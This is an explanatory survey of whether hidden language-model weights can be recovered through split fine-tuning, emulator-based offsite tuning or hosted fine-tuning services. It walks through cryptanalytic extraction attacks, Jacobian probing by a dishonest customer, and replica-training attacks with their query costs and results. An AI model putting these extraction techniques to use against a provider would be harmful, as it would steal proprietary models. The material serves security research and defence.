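# Can hidden model weights be recovered through split fine-tuning, emulators or adapters?

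## What fine-tuning without the weights means, and what counts as recovering them

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing machine-learning model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, for instance to make a general language model good at drafting insurance letters. Normally the model and the examples have to be on the same machine, which is a problem when different parties own them. The company that trained the model (the provider) wants to keep it secret because it was expensive to make. The company with the examples (the customer) may be unwilling to hand them over, or may lack the hardware to train a large model itself. Several arrangements let the customer fine-tune anyway, but in each the provider sends the customer something computed from the secret model, and a dishonest customer could try to rebuild the model from it.

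### The parts of a model

Most current language models are transformers. A small one might split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector of 64 numbers, and pass the vectors through eight blocks in a row. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token's vector separately. After the eighth block, a final matrix turns the vectors into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

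Blocks consist of layers. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) define a layer as a linear operation followed by a fixed non-linear one, f(a) = g(Wa + b). Here a is the incoming vector, W and b are a matrix and a vector of learned numbers, and g is often the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The learned numbers in all the layers together are the model's weights, which the provider wants to hide. The vectors that one layer passes to the next are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the input text. For a ten-token sentence, the activations between two blocks of the small model consist of 640 numbers.

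Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true next token a low probability. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The gradient calculation runs backwards from the last layer to the first, and it also produces the gradient with respect to the activations at every boundary between layers.

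Fine-tuning changes the weights from Θ to Θ + Δ. LoRA, a popular way to train fewer parameters, leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains only a low-rank correction, which is the product of two smaller matrices. Where the small model has a 64 × 64 matrix W of 4,096 weights, LoRA might add the product BA of a 64 × 4 matrix B and a 4 × 64 matrix A. Together, B and A contain only 512 numbers and are called a LoRA adapter. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another model's outputs or activations. Engineers use it to make small models out of large ones, and it is also the standard way to copy a model without permission.

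### Three ways to fine-tune a hidden model

In split fine-tuning, the two parties each run part of the network. Suppose the customer has blocks 1 and 8 of the small model and the provider keeps blocks 2 to 7, the trunk. The customer runs a ten-token sentence through block 1 and sends the resulting 640 numbers to the provider, which runs them through the trunk and returns another 640. The customer finishes the calculation, computes the loss and sends back the gradient at the trunk's output. The provider carries that gradient backwards through the trunk and returns the gradient at the trunk's input. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) splits LLaMA2-chat-7B this way. The customer held the first two and last two of its 32 blocks, plus the embedding and output layers, and the provider held the other 28 blocks. The model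 stays split after training, so every new token the customer generates also requires a pass through the trunk. A simpler, two-part version leaves the last layers with the provider, but then the customer must send its labels too. A language model's labels are just the text shifted by one token, so sending them reveals the text (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*).

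The emulator arrangement replaces this constant traffic with one exchange. In *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023), the provider sends the customer the model's original first and last layers, together with an emulator, which is a lossy, compressed substitute for the layers between them. The customer trains the outer layers against the emulator and returns them, and the provider plugs them into the full model. *Offsite-Tuning* calls the outer layers "the adapter", but "tunable layers" is plainer and avoids confusion with LoRA. The scheme makes sense only if the full model with the returned layers (the plug-in performance) beats both the untuned model and the customer's tuned emulator version. When the language model GPT2-XL was tested on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the untuned model scored 23.0%, the tuned emulator version 24.0% and the plugged-in model 28.2%. The customer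 therefore still needs the provider's full model to gain the last 4.2 points. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model reached 30.0%.

With a hosted service, the customer uploads its examples and gives up keeping them private. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, which cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell. It has one interface for training and one for predictions, both designed to hide the architecture and weights. The customer gets the tuned model's answers. A service can also provide more, such as the training loss, probabilities for the tokens it returns, or a downloadable copy of the LoRA adapter.

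| | Split, two parts | Split, three parts | Emulator | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer holds | First layers | First and last layers | Tunable layers and emulator | Its own data |
| Customer sends | Activations and labels | Activations; gradients at the trunk's exit | Trained tunable layers, once | Training examples, then prompts |
| Customer receives | Gradients at the cut | Trunk's outputs; gradients at the trunk's entrance | Tunable layers and emulator, once | Answers of the tuned model |
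| Trunk's outputs | No | Yes, for every input | No, only the emulator's imitation | No |
| Gradients from the real model | Yes | Yes | No, only through the emulator | No |
| Losses | If the provider reports them | Yes, the customer computes them | Only those of the emulator version | If the service reports them |
| Token probabilities | If the provider returns predictions | Yes, for the whole vocabulary | Only those of the emulator version | If the service returns them |
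| Downloadable adapters | None needed for the customer's layers; any in the trunk stay with the provider | As in the two-part split | None needed; the customer trained the layers itself | If the service offers them |

A customer in the three-part split gets activations and gradients in addition to everything a query to an ordinary prediction service would return. An emulator customer gets no messages from the real trunk about its own inputs, but it gets files of weights to study for as long as it likes.

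### Four grades of recovery

The most demanding goal would be to recover the exact weights, every number in its place. Jagielski and colleagues call this goal "purely a strawman", and two neurons are enough to show why. Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 5·ReLU(−x + 4).

For x = 1, the network gives 3·1 + 5·3 = 18. Swapping the two neurons reverses the order of the terms but leaves the sum the same for every x. The stored weights change from (2, −1, 3, −1, 4, 5) to (−1, 4, 5, 2, −1, 3), which differs in all six positions. An attacker who recovered the second list would have a perfect working copy but score zero on a number-by-number comparison.

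A layer with d hidden neurons has d! such orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, so ten neurons have 3,628,800. In a ReLU network, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weight by the same number without changing the result. In the example, 1.5·ReLU(4x − 2) equals 3·ReLU(2x − 1). Reordering works for any activation function, but this rescaling fails for some. In transformers, the heads of an attention layer (parallel copies of the attention calculation, each with its own matrices) can also be reordered, according to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), provided each head's matrices move with it. LoRA adapters have symmetries as well, since for any invertible matrix G, BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A.

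An attacker who sees only a model's behaviour can at best recover its weights up to a symmetry. (When the provider sends weights as files, as it does with the tunable layers, the customer already has them exactly.) Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this for one layer of OpenAI's commercial ada and babbage models. Through ordinary paid access, and for under $20, they recovered the last matrix, which produces the logits, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix G. If the logits are Uh, with U the last matrix and h the vector that enters it, then UG and G⁻¹h give the same logits, so someone who sees only logits cannot tell the two apart. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how a refinement narrows this down. The model's final normalisation step puts every h on a sphere, which restricts G from any invertible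 matrix to an orthogonal one, meaning a rotation or a mirror image. For a model like ada, with vectors of 1,024 numbers, this cuts the unknowns in G from 1,048,576 to 523,776. A customer in a three-part split does not face this ambiguity at the edges of the trunk, since it holds the last matrix and receives the vectors themselves. Reorderings inside the trunk remain possible, but a reordered copy works just as well for a thief.

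A functionally equivalent model gives the same output as the original on every possible input. This is a looser requirement, because the copy may have a different architecture. For example, adding a neuron that never fires to a network gives an equivalent network. Even so, Jagielski and colleagues proved that extracting a functionally equivalent copy of some two-layer networks only 3k neurons wide takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. For 30 neurons and the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image, that is about 10²⁴ queries, which is too many to be practical. The networks in the proof are contrived, since their output is zero almost everywhere and the attacker has to find the exception by chance. The same researchers did extract more ordinary two-layer networks in practice. The proof also assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs,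 so the bound doesn't apply to split fine-tuning when the provider sends out activations and gradients.

A weaker result than equivalence is a replica that scores well on accuracy or fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the replica gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. The two measures differ when the original makes errors. If the original gets 90 of 100 questions right, a replica with perfect fidelity also gets 90, and a replica that gets 95 right can agree with the original on at most 95. Accuracy matters more to a thief who wants a product, and fidelity to someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the original. For large language models, a replica is the realistic goal. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge complete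 recovery of the weights impractical at billions of parameters.

### Cheaper than asking

Anyone who can use a model can try to copy it by sending prompts, collecting the answers and training a replica on the pairs. The only limits are the attacker's query budget and skill at training. A customer who has paid for a fine-tuned model must be able to use it, so this route is open in all three arrangements. An arrangement therefore leaks only if its messages let an attacker build an equally good replica with less effort than through ordinary queries to the finished model, where effort includes queries, computing time and data.

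The baseline depends on what an ordinary query returns. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last matrix of ada for less than $20 using only a normal prediction interface, so by this test an arrangement that disclosed that matrix would have leaked less than $20 worth of information. Recovering the same matrix from a service that returns only text would cost much more, so disclosing it there would count as a serious leak.

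A model is also easier to copy when customers already hold some of its layers. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, studied a small image classifier whose first layers sat with the customers and the rest with a server. When customers could also get predictions, existing copying methods worked very well, since only the server's layers were left to learn. With five layers on the server and two million queries, even random noise was good enough as input. Li and colleagues concluded that the server should refuse predictions and return only gradients. That is possible while several parties are training a model together, but hardly possible for a provider whose customer wants to use the result. In a three-part split, the customer computes the predictions itself, so the provider can't withhold them.

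### Attacks in the other direction

Nearly all of the large literature on attacks against split learning, the general method of dividing a network between parties, treats the client as the victim rather than the server. Researchers mostly present split learning as a way for organisations such as hospitals to train a model without sharing records, so they have asked whether the server can recover those records. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) tabulates about thirty attacks, which aim to reconstruct a client's inputs, infer its labels, or corrupt the model through poisoned data and hidden triggers. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes four classes of attack, none of which has theft of the server's layers as a goal either. It does mention a client that distils the server's model, but only as a step towards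 obtaining other clients' data.

Some titles mislead on this point. In *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021), the server steals the client's layers. In *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), a malicious client tries to recover other clients' training examples. Chen and colleagues split LLaMA2 in a way that looks just like the commercial case, but their attacker is the provider and its target is the customer's text.

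Success in that direction does little to show that a customer could recover the provider's trunk. The provider in Chen and colleagues' attack knows the original weights of the customer's few layers, because it supplied them or because they are public, and fine-tuning has changed them only a little. A customer who wants the trunk must recover 28 blocks without an earlier copy to start from. However, Li and colleagues in 2023 still described themselves as the first to show that a client can extract the server's layers in split federated learning, a variant with many clients. Few people have tried, so the shortage of published thefts is weak evidence that the trunk is safe.

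## What activations and gradients reveal about a hidden layer

A customer who sees the numbers that enter and leave a hidden layer can sometimes calculate the layer's weights. If the layer is linear, this only requires solving a set of linear equations. Each non-linear step between the weights and the numbers the customer sees makes the calculation harder.

### A linear layer

Suppose a layer y = Wx has two inputs, two outputs and no bias, and its hidden matrix W has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). The customer sends x = (1, 1) and receives y = (3, 2), then sends (1, −1) and receives (1, −4). If the unknown top row is (p, q), then p + q = 3 and p − q = 1, so p = 2 and q = 1. For the bottom row (r, s), r + s = 2 and r − s = −4, so r = −1 and s = 3.

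For a layer with d inputs, the customer needs d input-output pairs whose input vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If X has the input vectors as its columns and Y has the outputs, then W = YX⁻¹. If the customer had sent (2, 2) after (1, 1), it would have received (6, 4), which is double the earlier output and adds no information. If the layer also has a bias, the customer needs one more pair.

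A customer who runs all the later layers can also recover W from gradients. The customer computes g, the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, and backpropagation returns Wᵀg at the layer's input. For g = (1, 0), the result is (2, 1), the top row of W, and for g = (0, 1), it is (−1, 3), the bottom row. In general, d linearly independent gradients determine W.

For a linear model with a single output, f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to the input is the entire weight vector. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) start from this observation in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They were worried about services that explain a prediction by showing how sensitive it is to each input, which amounts to publishing the gradient. For a one-layer classifier of 784-pixel handwritten digits, one gradient query was enough to reproduce the model, compared with 784 ordinary queries.

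### One hidden layer with ReLU

Milli and colleagues' main theorem covers two-layer networks, f(x) = Σ wᵢ·ReLU(Aᵢ·x), whose h hidden neurons have linearly independent weight vectors Aᵢ. An attacker who can get both the value and the gradient of f at chosen inputs can, with high probability, build a functionally equivalent copy from on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the input dimension d. If queries return only the value of f, the attacker needs at least on the order of d·h of them, because each gives one number instead of the d numbers in a gradient.

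The attacker looks for kinks in f, the points where a neuron switches on or off. Between kinks, f is linear and its gradient is constant. Where neuron i switches, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. The attacker picks a random line through the input space, locates a kink on it by binary search, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. Repeating this for each kink gives all h vectors wᵢAᵢ, apart from their signs.

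The small network from the previous section, 3·ReLU(2x − 1) + 5·ReLU(−x + 4), shows why the signs are missing. Its slope is −5 below x = 0.5, 1 between 0.5 and 4, and 6 above 4, so the slope jumps by 6 and then by 5. Reversing the second neuron to 5·ReLU(x − 4) changes the slopes to 0, 6 and 11, but the jumps are still 6 and 5. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ by z, which has no kink, so the jump is the same whichever side of the boundary the neuron is active on.

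Milli and colleagues settle the signs with values of f, by solving 2h linear equations. Here one value is enough, since at x = 1 the original network gives 18 and the altered one gives 3. (The slopes themselves would also settle it in this example. Only the differences between them lose the sign.)

The theorem assumes that the hidden neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, so it doesn't cover the feedforward part of a standard transformer block. That part has d inputs and about 4d hidden neurons, but at most d of their weight vectors can be linearly independent. Milli and colleagues also left open whether the result extends to networks with even one more layer. For larger image classifiers, they trained a copy to match both the original's gradients and its predictions. Using gradients cut the number of queries about a hundredfold for a small convolutional network, but only about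 tenfold for the much deeper VGG11 and ResNet-18.

### Deeper ReLU networks

In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the search for kinks to deeper networks, using only outputs. They borrowed from cryptanalysis, because a network, like many ciphers, alternates linear and non-linear steps. Their attacker estimates slopes from tiny changes to the input, recovers one layer's weights up to sign, works out the signs, and uses the recovered layer to attack the next. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries in under an hour. But finding the signs took time exponential in the number of neurons, which limited the attack to about three layers.

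*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a much faster search for the signs of the weights and demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters. But the experiment assumed that the attacker already had all the weights apart from their signs. Liu and colleagues report that in practice the existing method for recovering the weights without their signs failed beyond the third layer.

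Liu and colleagues' own attack runs end to end, but on tiny networks, with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. For a classifier of small colour photographs, it took over 700 million queries and about 19½ hours. It recovered 99.9% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing ones affected about a quarter of the inputs. The percentage makes the result look better than it is because most of the weights were in the first layer.

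With 16 neurons per layer, the attack broke down at layer 7. Liu and colleagues recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in each deeper layer when they supplied perfect copies of the earlier layers, but the share fell to 76% by layer 7 when they used the attack's own reconstructions instead.

Work from 2026 has mostly reduced what the attacker needs rather than extending the attacks to larger networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require the attacker to know the number and width of the layers. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses only the predicted class, without scores. Its target networks had four and six hidden layers of width 16, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

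*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) studies an attacker closer to a split fine-tuning customer, because it has gradients and hidden activations. The attacker also had some help from the true parameters, but still recovered no ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest synthetic network. It recovered 51 to 57 neurons there when the network used Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. A plausible reason is that a leaky ReLU still passes some signal where an ordinary ReLU would block it completely.

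### Parts of a transformer block

Comparable results for transformers cover parts of a block, or very simplified one-layer models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover a single attention head whose output is one number. When the input is a single token, that token gets all the attention, so the attacker can work out the value weights directly from the outputs. With two tokens, the attention weights follow an S-shaped curve, which the attacker can invert to turn each output into a linear equation in the unknown weights. On the order of d² queries are enough.

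Real models add up the outputs of many heads, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that different settings of several heads can produce identical outputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by treating indistinguishable heads as one. Its method needs exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H heads, which is about 2.1 billion for 32 heads and d = 4,096.

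 Their guarantee assumes exact answers. It also recovers the query and key matrices only as a product, since no output could separate the two.

The feedforward part of most current models uses smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU, which have no kinks. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses curvature instead. The matrix of second derivatives of any output is a weighted sum of terms wwᵀ, one for each hidden neuron's weight vector w. Only the weighting differs between outputs, so an attacker with several such matrices can look for the vectors they have in common. In small image transformers with 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons per block, 8,193 queries gave the directions of these vectors with an average cosine similarity above 0.91, where 1 means identical. Hasan and Vassilev then fitted the remaining parameters and put the copy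 into the original classifier, which gave the same answer as before on over 92% of images. They name split inference as a setting where an attacker might have such access.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) describes an attack on feedforward blocks from real language models. These blocks are gated, meaning each hidden unit multiplies two learned projections of the input. Comparing the block's outputs for x and −x lets the attacker work on the two projections separately. For one layer of Gemma-3-1B, with 1,152 inputs and outputs and 6,912 hidden units, the copy's median error was 0.49%. The runs on Qwen3-0.6B used between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries per layer, which would take 27 hours to 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query.

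All of this relied on direct access to the feedforward part, both to feed in vectors and to read its output. Shi and Fu say that nobody has shown how to obtain those inner responses from a complete model's outputs.

### What a customer with both ends sees

In a three-part split, the customer sees the trunk's inputs and outputs, and also receives gradients. When the customer sends the gradient g at the trunk's output, the provider returns the gradient at the trunk's input, which is the vector-Jacobian product gᵀJ. Here J is the trunk's Jacobian at that input, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j.

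If the text is a single token, the trunk maps d numbers to d numbers. Since g comes from the customer's machine, a dishonest customer could replace it with any vector. Sending (1, 0, 0, …) would return the top row of J, sending (0, 1, 0, …) would return the next row, and d such products would give the whole matrix. Longer texts need more products, because each output position also depends on earlier tokens. Ordinary training usually gives only one product at each input, and the inputs keep changing.

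For a linear layer, J equals W, but for a nonlinear function, J describes the behavior only near the chosen input. If the earlier 2 × 2 layer ends in a ReLU, then at x = (1, 1) both outputs are positive and J still equals W. At (1, −1) the layer computes (1, −4) before the ReLU, which sets the second output to zero, so the bottom row of J is (0, 0). For two linear layers in succession, J = W₂W₁, and this product alone doesn't determine either matrix. The Jacobian of a 28-block trunk likewise combines the effects of all 28 blocks into one matrix.

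### Enough equations, but no solution

The messages could determine the trunk's weights, judging only by how many numbers they contain. The following estimate is arithmetic, not a published result. A standard block of width d has about 12d² weights, 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feedforward part. For d = 4,096, that is about 201 million weights per block, or 5.6 billion across 28 blocks. Each token position yields 4,096 output numbers, so about 1.4 million positions, for example 1,400 documents of 1,000 tokens, would supply as many equations as there are unknown weights. Counting the returned gradients too would halve the number of positions needed.

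These equations are much harder to solve than p + q = 3 because the unknown weights multiply one another from layer to layer and pass through non-linear functions. No general method solves such a system at this size. An attacker can guess the weights and improve the guess by gradient descent, but this trains a replica, with no guarantee of recovering the original weights. The exact attacks succeed because they find inputs that isolate one neuron or one head, and nobody has shown how to do that for a block in the middle of a trunk.

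Even for one feedforward part, counting equations gives only the minimum number of second-derivative matrices needed. Hasan and Vassilev calculate that their attack needs at least five, but they call this bound "necessary but not sufficient" and use 16.

Symmetries, such as the rescaling of a ReLU neuron's weights, also make some of the equations redundant, so counting the equations overstates how much they constrain the weights.

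Rounding does more damage. Liu and colleagues assume that outputs are computed in 64-bit arithmetic, but language models commonly run in 16-bit formats. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason the exact attacks don't apply to its own 16-bit image models. Estimating a second derivative means dividing small differences between outputs by the square of the step size, so with a step of 0.01, an output error of 0.001 can grow to an error of 10. Larger steps reduce this error but average the curvature over a wider range. A customer who receives gradients should fare better, since they need to take differences only once.

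When Shi and Fu ran a Qwen feedforward part in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, their copy had a median error of 4.6% and only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched exactly. But rounding is a poor defence against an approximate copy. Hasan and Vassilev found that rounded outputs spoiled their attack at its original step size, but a better-chosen step size restored the similarity to 0.92.

Recovery can also fail because the inputs are too similar. If every vector that reaches a linear layer is a multiple of (1, 1), no amount of data determines W, and a ReLU neuron that never switches on doesn't affect outputs or gradients. Activations from ordinary text probably cover only a small part of the space. A dishonest customer could send the trunk arbitrary vectors instead, unless the provider checks for them, but normalisation inside each block limits how much this helps. Shi and Fu needed some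 very small inputs and some very large ones to tell certain weights apart, and normalisation rescales both to about the same size before they reach the feedforward part. A thief who only wants a model that works on ordinary text doesn't need weights that such text never uses, which makes training a replica on the recorded messages more attractive than solving for the weights.

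## Attacks on the provider's layers in split learning

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested whether a dishonest customer could copy the layers held only on the server. They used image classifiers rather than language models, but their experiments are still the main published evidence on this question.

### What the attacker knows

Li and colleagues studied split federated learning, in which several customers, each with its own images, jointly train a model split into two parts. The server updates its own layers during training. Before each new pass through the training data, it also averages the customers' versions of the first layers and sends every customer the average.

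The attacker is one of these customers. It has the weights of the first layers because it runs them, and Li and colleagues assume it also knows the loss function and the architecture of the server's layers. It can send any activations with any label and get a gradient back, but it never gets a prediction. Li and colleagues withhold predictions to block ordinary copying methods. This also rules out the exact method of Milli and colleagues, which needs the network's output values to find the signs of the weights.

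However, a customer may be able to work out the predictions from the gradients. Suppose a model has two classes and gives the first a probability of 0.9. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the server returns a gradient of 0.1v if the customer claims the label is class 1 and −0.9v if it claims class 2, where v is the same vector. The customer can therefore calculate the probabilities by comparing the lengths of the two gradients. With ten classes, the customer can request a gradient for each label and look for the probabilities that make p₁g₁ + … + p₁₀g₁₀ equal zero. This method follows from the formula for the loss, but it would work only if the server's weights barely changed between the ten queries. Li and colleagues did not try it, so their results may understate what a customer could achieve.

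### Five ways to train a replica

All five attacks keep the customer's own layers and train a replica of the server's layers, starting from random weights. They differ in which examples they use and how they use the gradients.

The Craft attack needs no data. The attacker starts with random noise, picks a label, and uses the returned gradients to change the noise over 20 or 50 steps, until the server's model has a low loss for that label. This produces one input with a matching label. The attacker makes many of these pairs and trains the replica on them.

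In the GAN attack, the attacker trains a second network, a generator, to produce such inputs in bulk. Generators tend to produce the same few inputs, so Li and colleagues added a loss term that rewards variety. The server's model assigns the generated inputs their intended labels with low loss, even though they don't look like photographs.

Gradient matching requires real images that resemble the original training data. The attacker trains the replica to minimise

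L_GM = ‖∇ₓL(S(C(x)), y) − ∇ₓL(V(C(x)), y)‖²,

where x is an image, y a label, C the customer's layers, V the server's layers and S the replica. The attacker can compute the first gradient itself. It gets the second by taking the server's reply and carrying it back through C. For each image it asks for gradients under several labels, to get as much information as possible. Training on this loss is slow because it involves derivatives of derivatives. With eight layers on the server, the whole attack took about 93 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with about five minutes for the Train attack.

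In the Train attack, the attacker has some of the original training images with their correct labels and trains the replica on them in the ordinary way, without using the provider's gradients. SoftTrain uses the same images but adds information from those gradients to the labels. For a picture of a cat, the attacker also gives some weight to other classes, depending on how closely the gradient for each wrong label resembles the gradient for the correct one.

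### Results on small images

Li and colleagues mainly attacked VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 91.89% of the test images correctly. In the fine-tuning setting, where the server's weights stay fixed or nearly fixed, the attacker could make 100,000 gradient queries. The table gives the replicas' accuracy in per cent.

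| Attack | Attacker's data | 2 layers on server | 5 layers on server | 8 layers on server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | None | 91.64 | 83.46 | 35.48 |
| GAN | None | 91.86 | 84.93 | 18.82 |
| Gradient matching | Similar images | 92.02 | 80.28 | 12.45 |
| Train | 1,000 training images | 92.05 | 90.82 | 70.28 |
| SoftTrain | 1,000 training images | 91.99 | 90.48 | 71.32 |
| Baseline: whole model from scratch | 1,000 training images | 49.64 | 49.64 | 49.64 |

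With two layers on the server, every attack matched the original, and gradient matching had the highest fidelity, agreeing with the original on 99.87% of images. With eight layers, gradient matching was hardly better than guessing, which would score 10%. Li and colleagues report that the replica could no longer learn to match the gradients.

An imperfect replica can still be useful. Li and colleagues used the Train replicas to alter images slightly so that the original would give a particular wrong answer. The altered images worked every time with five layers on the server and 34% of the time with eight.

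The attacks without training images depended heavily on the number of queries. When Li and colleagues cut the number to 10,000 and left five layers on the server, Craft fell to 76.7%, GAN to 80.6% and gradient matching to 65.8%. Gradient matching also needed the right architecture. It scored between 11% and 18% when the replica had one layer too many or too few, or layers of the wrong width. Such mistakes lowered the Train attack's score by less than one percentage point.

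Gradients are less useful to an attacker while the server's weights are changing, because gradients collected early in training come from weights that are now out of date. Li and colleagues tested this by training the classifier from scratch with ten customers and starting the gradient attacks after 160 of 200 passes through the data. With five layers on the server, Craft dropped to 36%, GAN to 40% and gradient matching to 12%. Train still reached 90%, though the attacker had 5,000 images in this test. The fake inputs also lowered the original model's accuracy by two to three points, which a watchful provider might notice.

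Changing weights turned out to be a weak defence, however. *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) improved the generator attack and reached 81.3% against five server layers without any training data, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier method. With just 50 training images, its replica came within 7% of the original's accuracy. A provider that fine-tunes a language model also may not change its own layers at all. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the trunk stays frozen and only the customer's layers are trained. The results with fixed weights are the relevant ones for such a provider.

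### Harder images and other networks

The attacks did worse on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. The original classifier scored 68.64%. Gradient matching equalled that score with two or three layers on the server, but fell to 57.87% with four and to 1.28% with five, which is about the level of guessing. Craft fell from 66.44% with two layers to 15.4% with five. The Train attack with 1,000 images (about ten per class) scored more than 20 points below the original when the server had five layers.

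On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, Li and colleagues gave the Train attacker up to a fifth of the training data. The replica still fell about 10 points short, even when the server held only two layers.

The number of server layers is only a rough guide to how difficult an attack will be. Gradient matching on CIFAR-10 reached 91.86% accuracy against MobileNetV2, another image network, with five layers or blocks on the server. That is close to the original model's 93.82% and higher than the 80.28% the attack reached against VGG-11. But Li and colleagues found MobileNetV2 more resistant than VGG-11 to the Train attack, so which architecture is safer depends on the attack.

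### Where the leak comes from

The Train attack was among the strongest in these experiments, and it did not use the gradients, so its success is not evidence that gradients reveal the server's layers. With five layers on the server, it scored 90.82%, while the baseline scored 49.64% from the same 1,000 images. The only difference was that the Train attacker started with the six layers that the protocol had given it. Three disclosed layers were enough to raise the score to 70.28%.

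This makes sense because the early layers of an image classifier turn pixels into features such as edges, textures and parts of objects, which take a lot of data to learn. Once a customer has good features, it can learn to sort them into ten classes from relatively few examples. Adding noise to the gradients, or limiting how many the customer can request, would not hinder this.

Gradients did help in some of the experiments. They let an attacker without any suitable images copy up to five layers quite well. They also made a clear difference on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, where the original model scored 74.62%. With five layers on the server, Train reached 67.70%, while SoftTrain, which uses extra labels obtained from gradients, reached 74.46%.

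The baseline also makes the disclosed layers look more valuable than they may be. A real thief with 1,000 photographs would not train a network from scratch, but would download a public image model and adapt it. Li and colleagues did not include this comparison. If a public model's early layers had worked nearly as well as the disclosed ones, the provider would have lost very little by disclosing them. A better sign that something specific to the original leaked is that Train's replica agreed with it on 94.84% of images. If the two had made their mistakes independently, they would have agreed on only about 84%. (Some of the extra agreement must come from pictures that are hard for any classifier.)

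### Protecting the provider exposes the customer

Keeping nearly all the layers on the server might make copying harder, but Li and colleagues point out that it would also weaken the customer's privacy. The fewer layers the customer runs, the more closely its activations resemble the original images, and the more easily the server can reconstruct those images.

To measure the conflict between protecting the customer's data and protecting the provider's layers, the experiment had the server train a network to turn activations back into pictures. A larger reconstruction error means better protection for the customer, while a less accurate replica means better protection for the provider. Moving from four server layers to five cut the reconstruction error by about half, from 0.0217 to 0.0114, but lowered the accuracy of the Train attacker's replica by less than one percentage point, from 91.02%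 to 90.23%.

Li and colleagues tried to ease the conflict with L1 regularisation, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights in the customer's layers to the training loss. This penalty pushes many weights towards zero, so the disclosed layers extract less information useful to a thief. With five layers on the server, the lightest penalty cut the original model's accuracy from 91.71% to 90.43% and the replica's from 90.23% to 87.45%. It also raised the image-reconstruction error from 0.0114 to 0.0270, so both sides benefited.

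Heavier penalties gave a worse trade-off. The heaviest reduced the original model's accuracy by 6.7 points to 85.00% and the replica's to 76.45%, which left the replica 8.6 points behind instead of 1.5. With four layers on the server, the same penalty lowered the original's accuracy by 8.5 points and left the replica only 2.4 points behind. The defence also has to be applied while the customer's layers are being trained, so a provider with a finished language model would need to retrain the layers it plans to hand out.

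The conflict may be different for language models, because holding more layers may not protect the customer's text much. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, after its third or sixth layer. At either depth, an observer at the split who had a copy of the customer's layers recovered between 94% and 98% of the tokens from activations alone. A provider that supplied those layers would have such a copy. For the split after layer 6, adding gradients raised recovery from 94.20% to 97.38% and nearly tripled the share of 32-token passages reconstructed perfectly. If these results also hold for larger models and longer texts, a provider could keep a few more layers without greatly reducing the customer's privacy.

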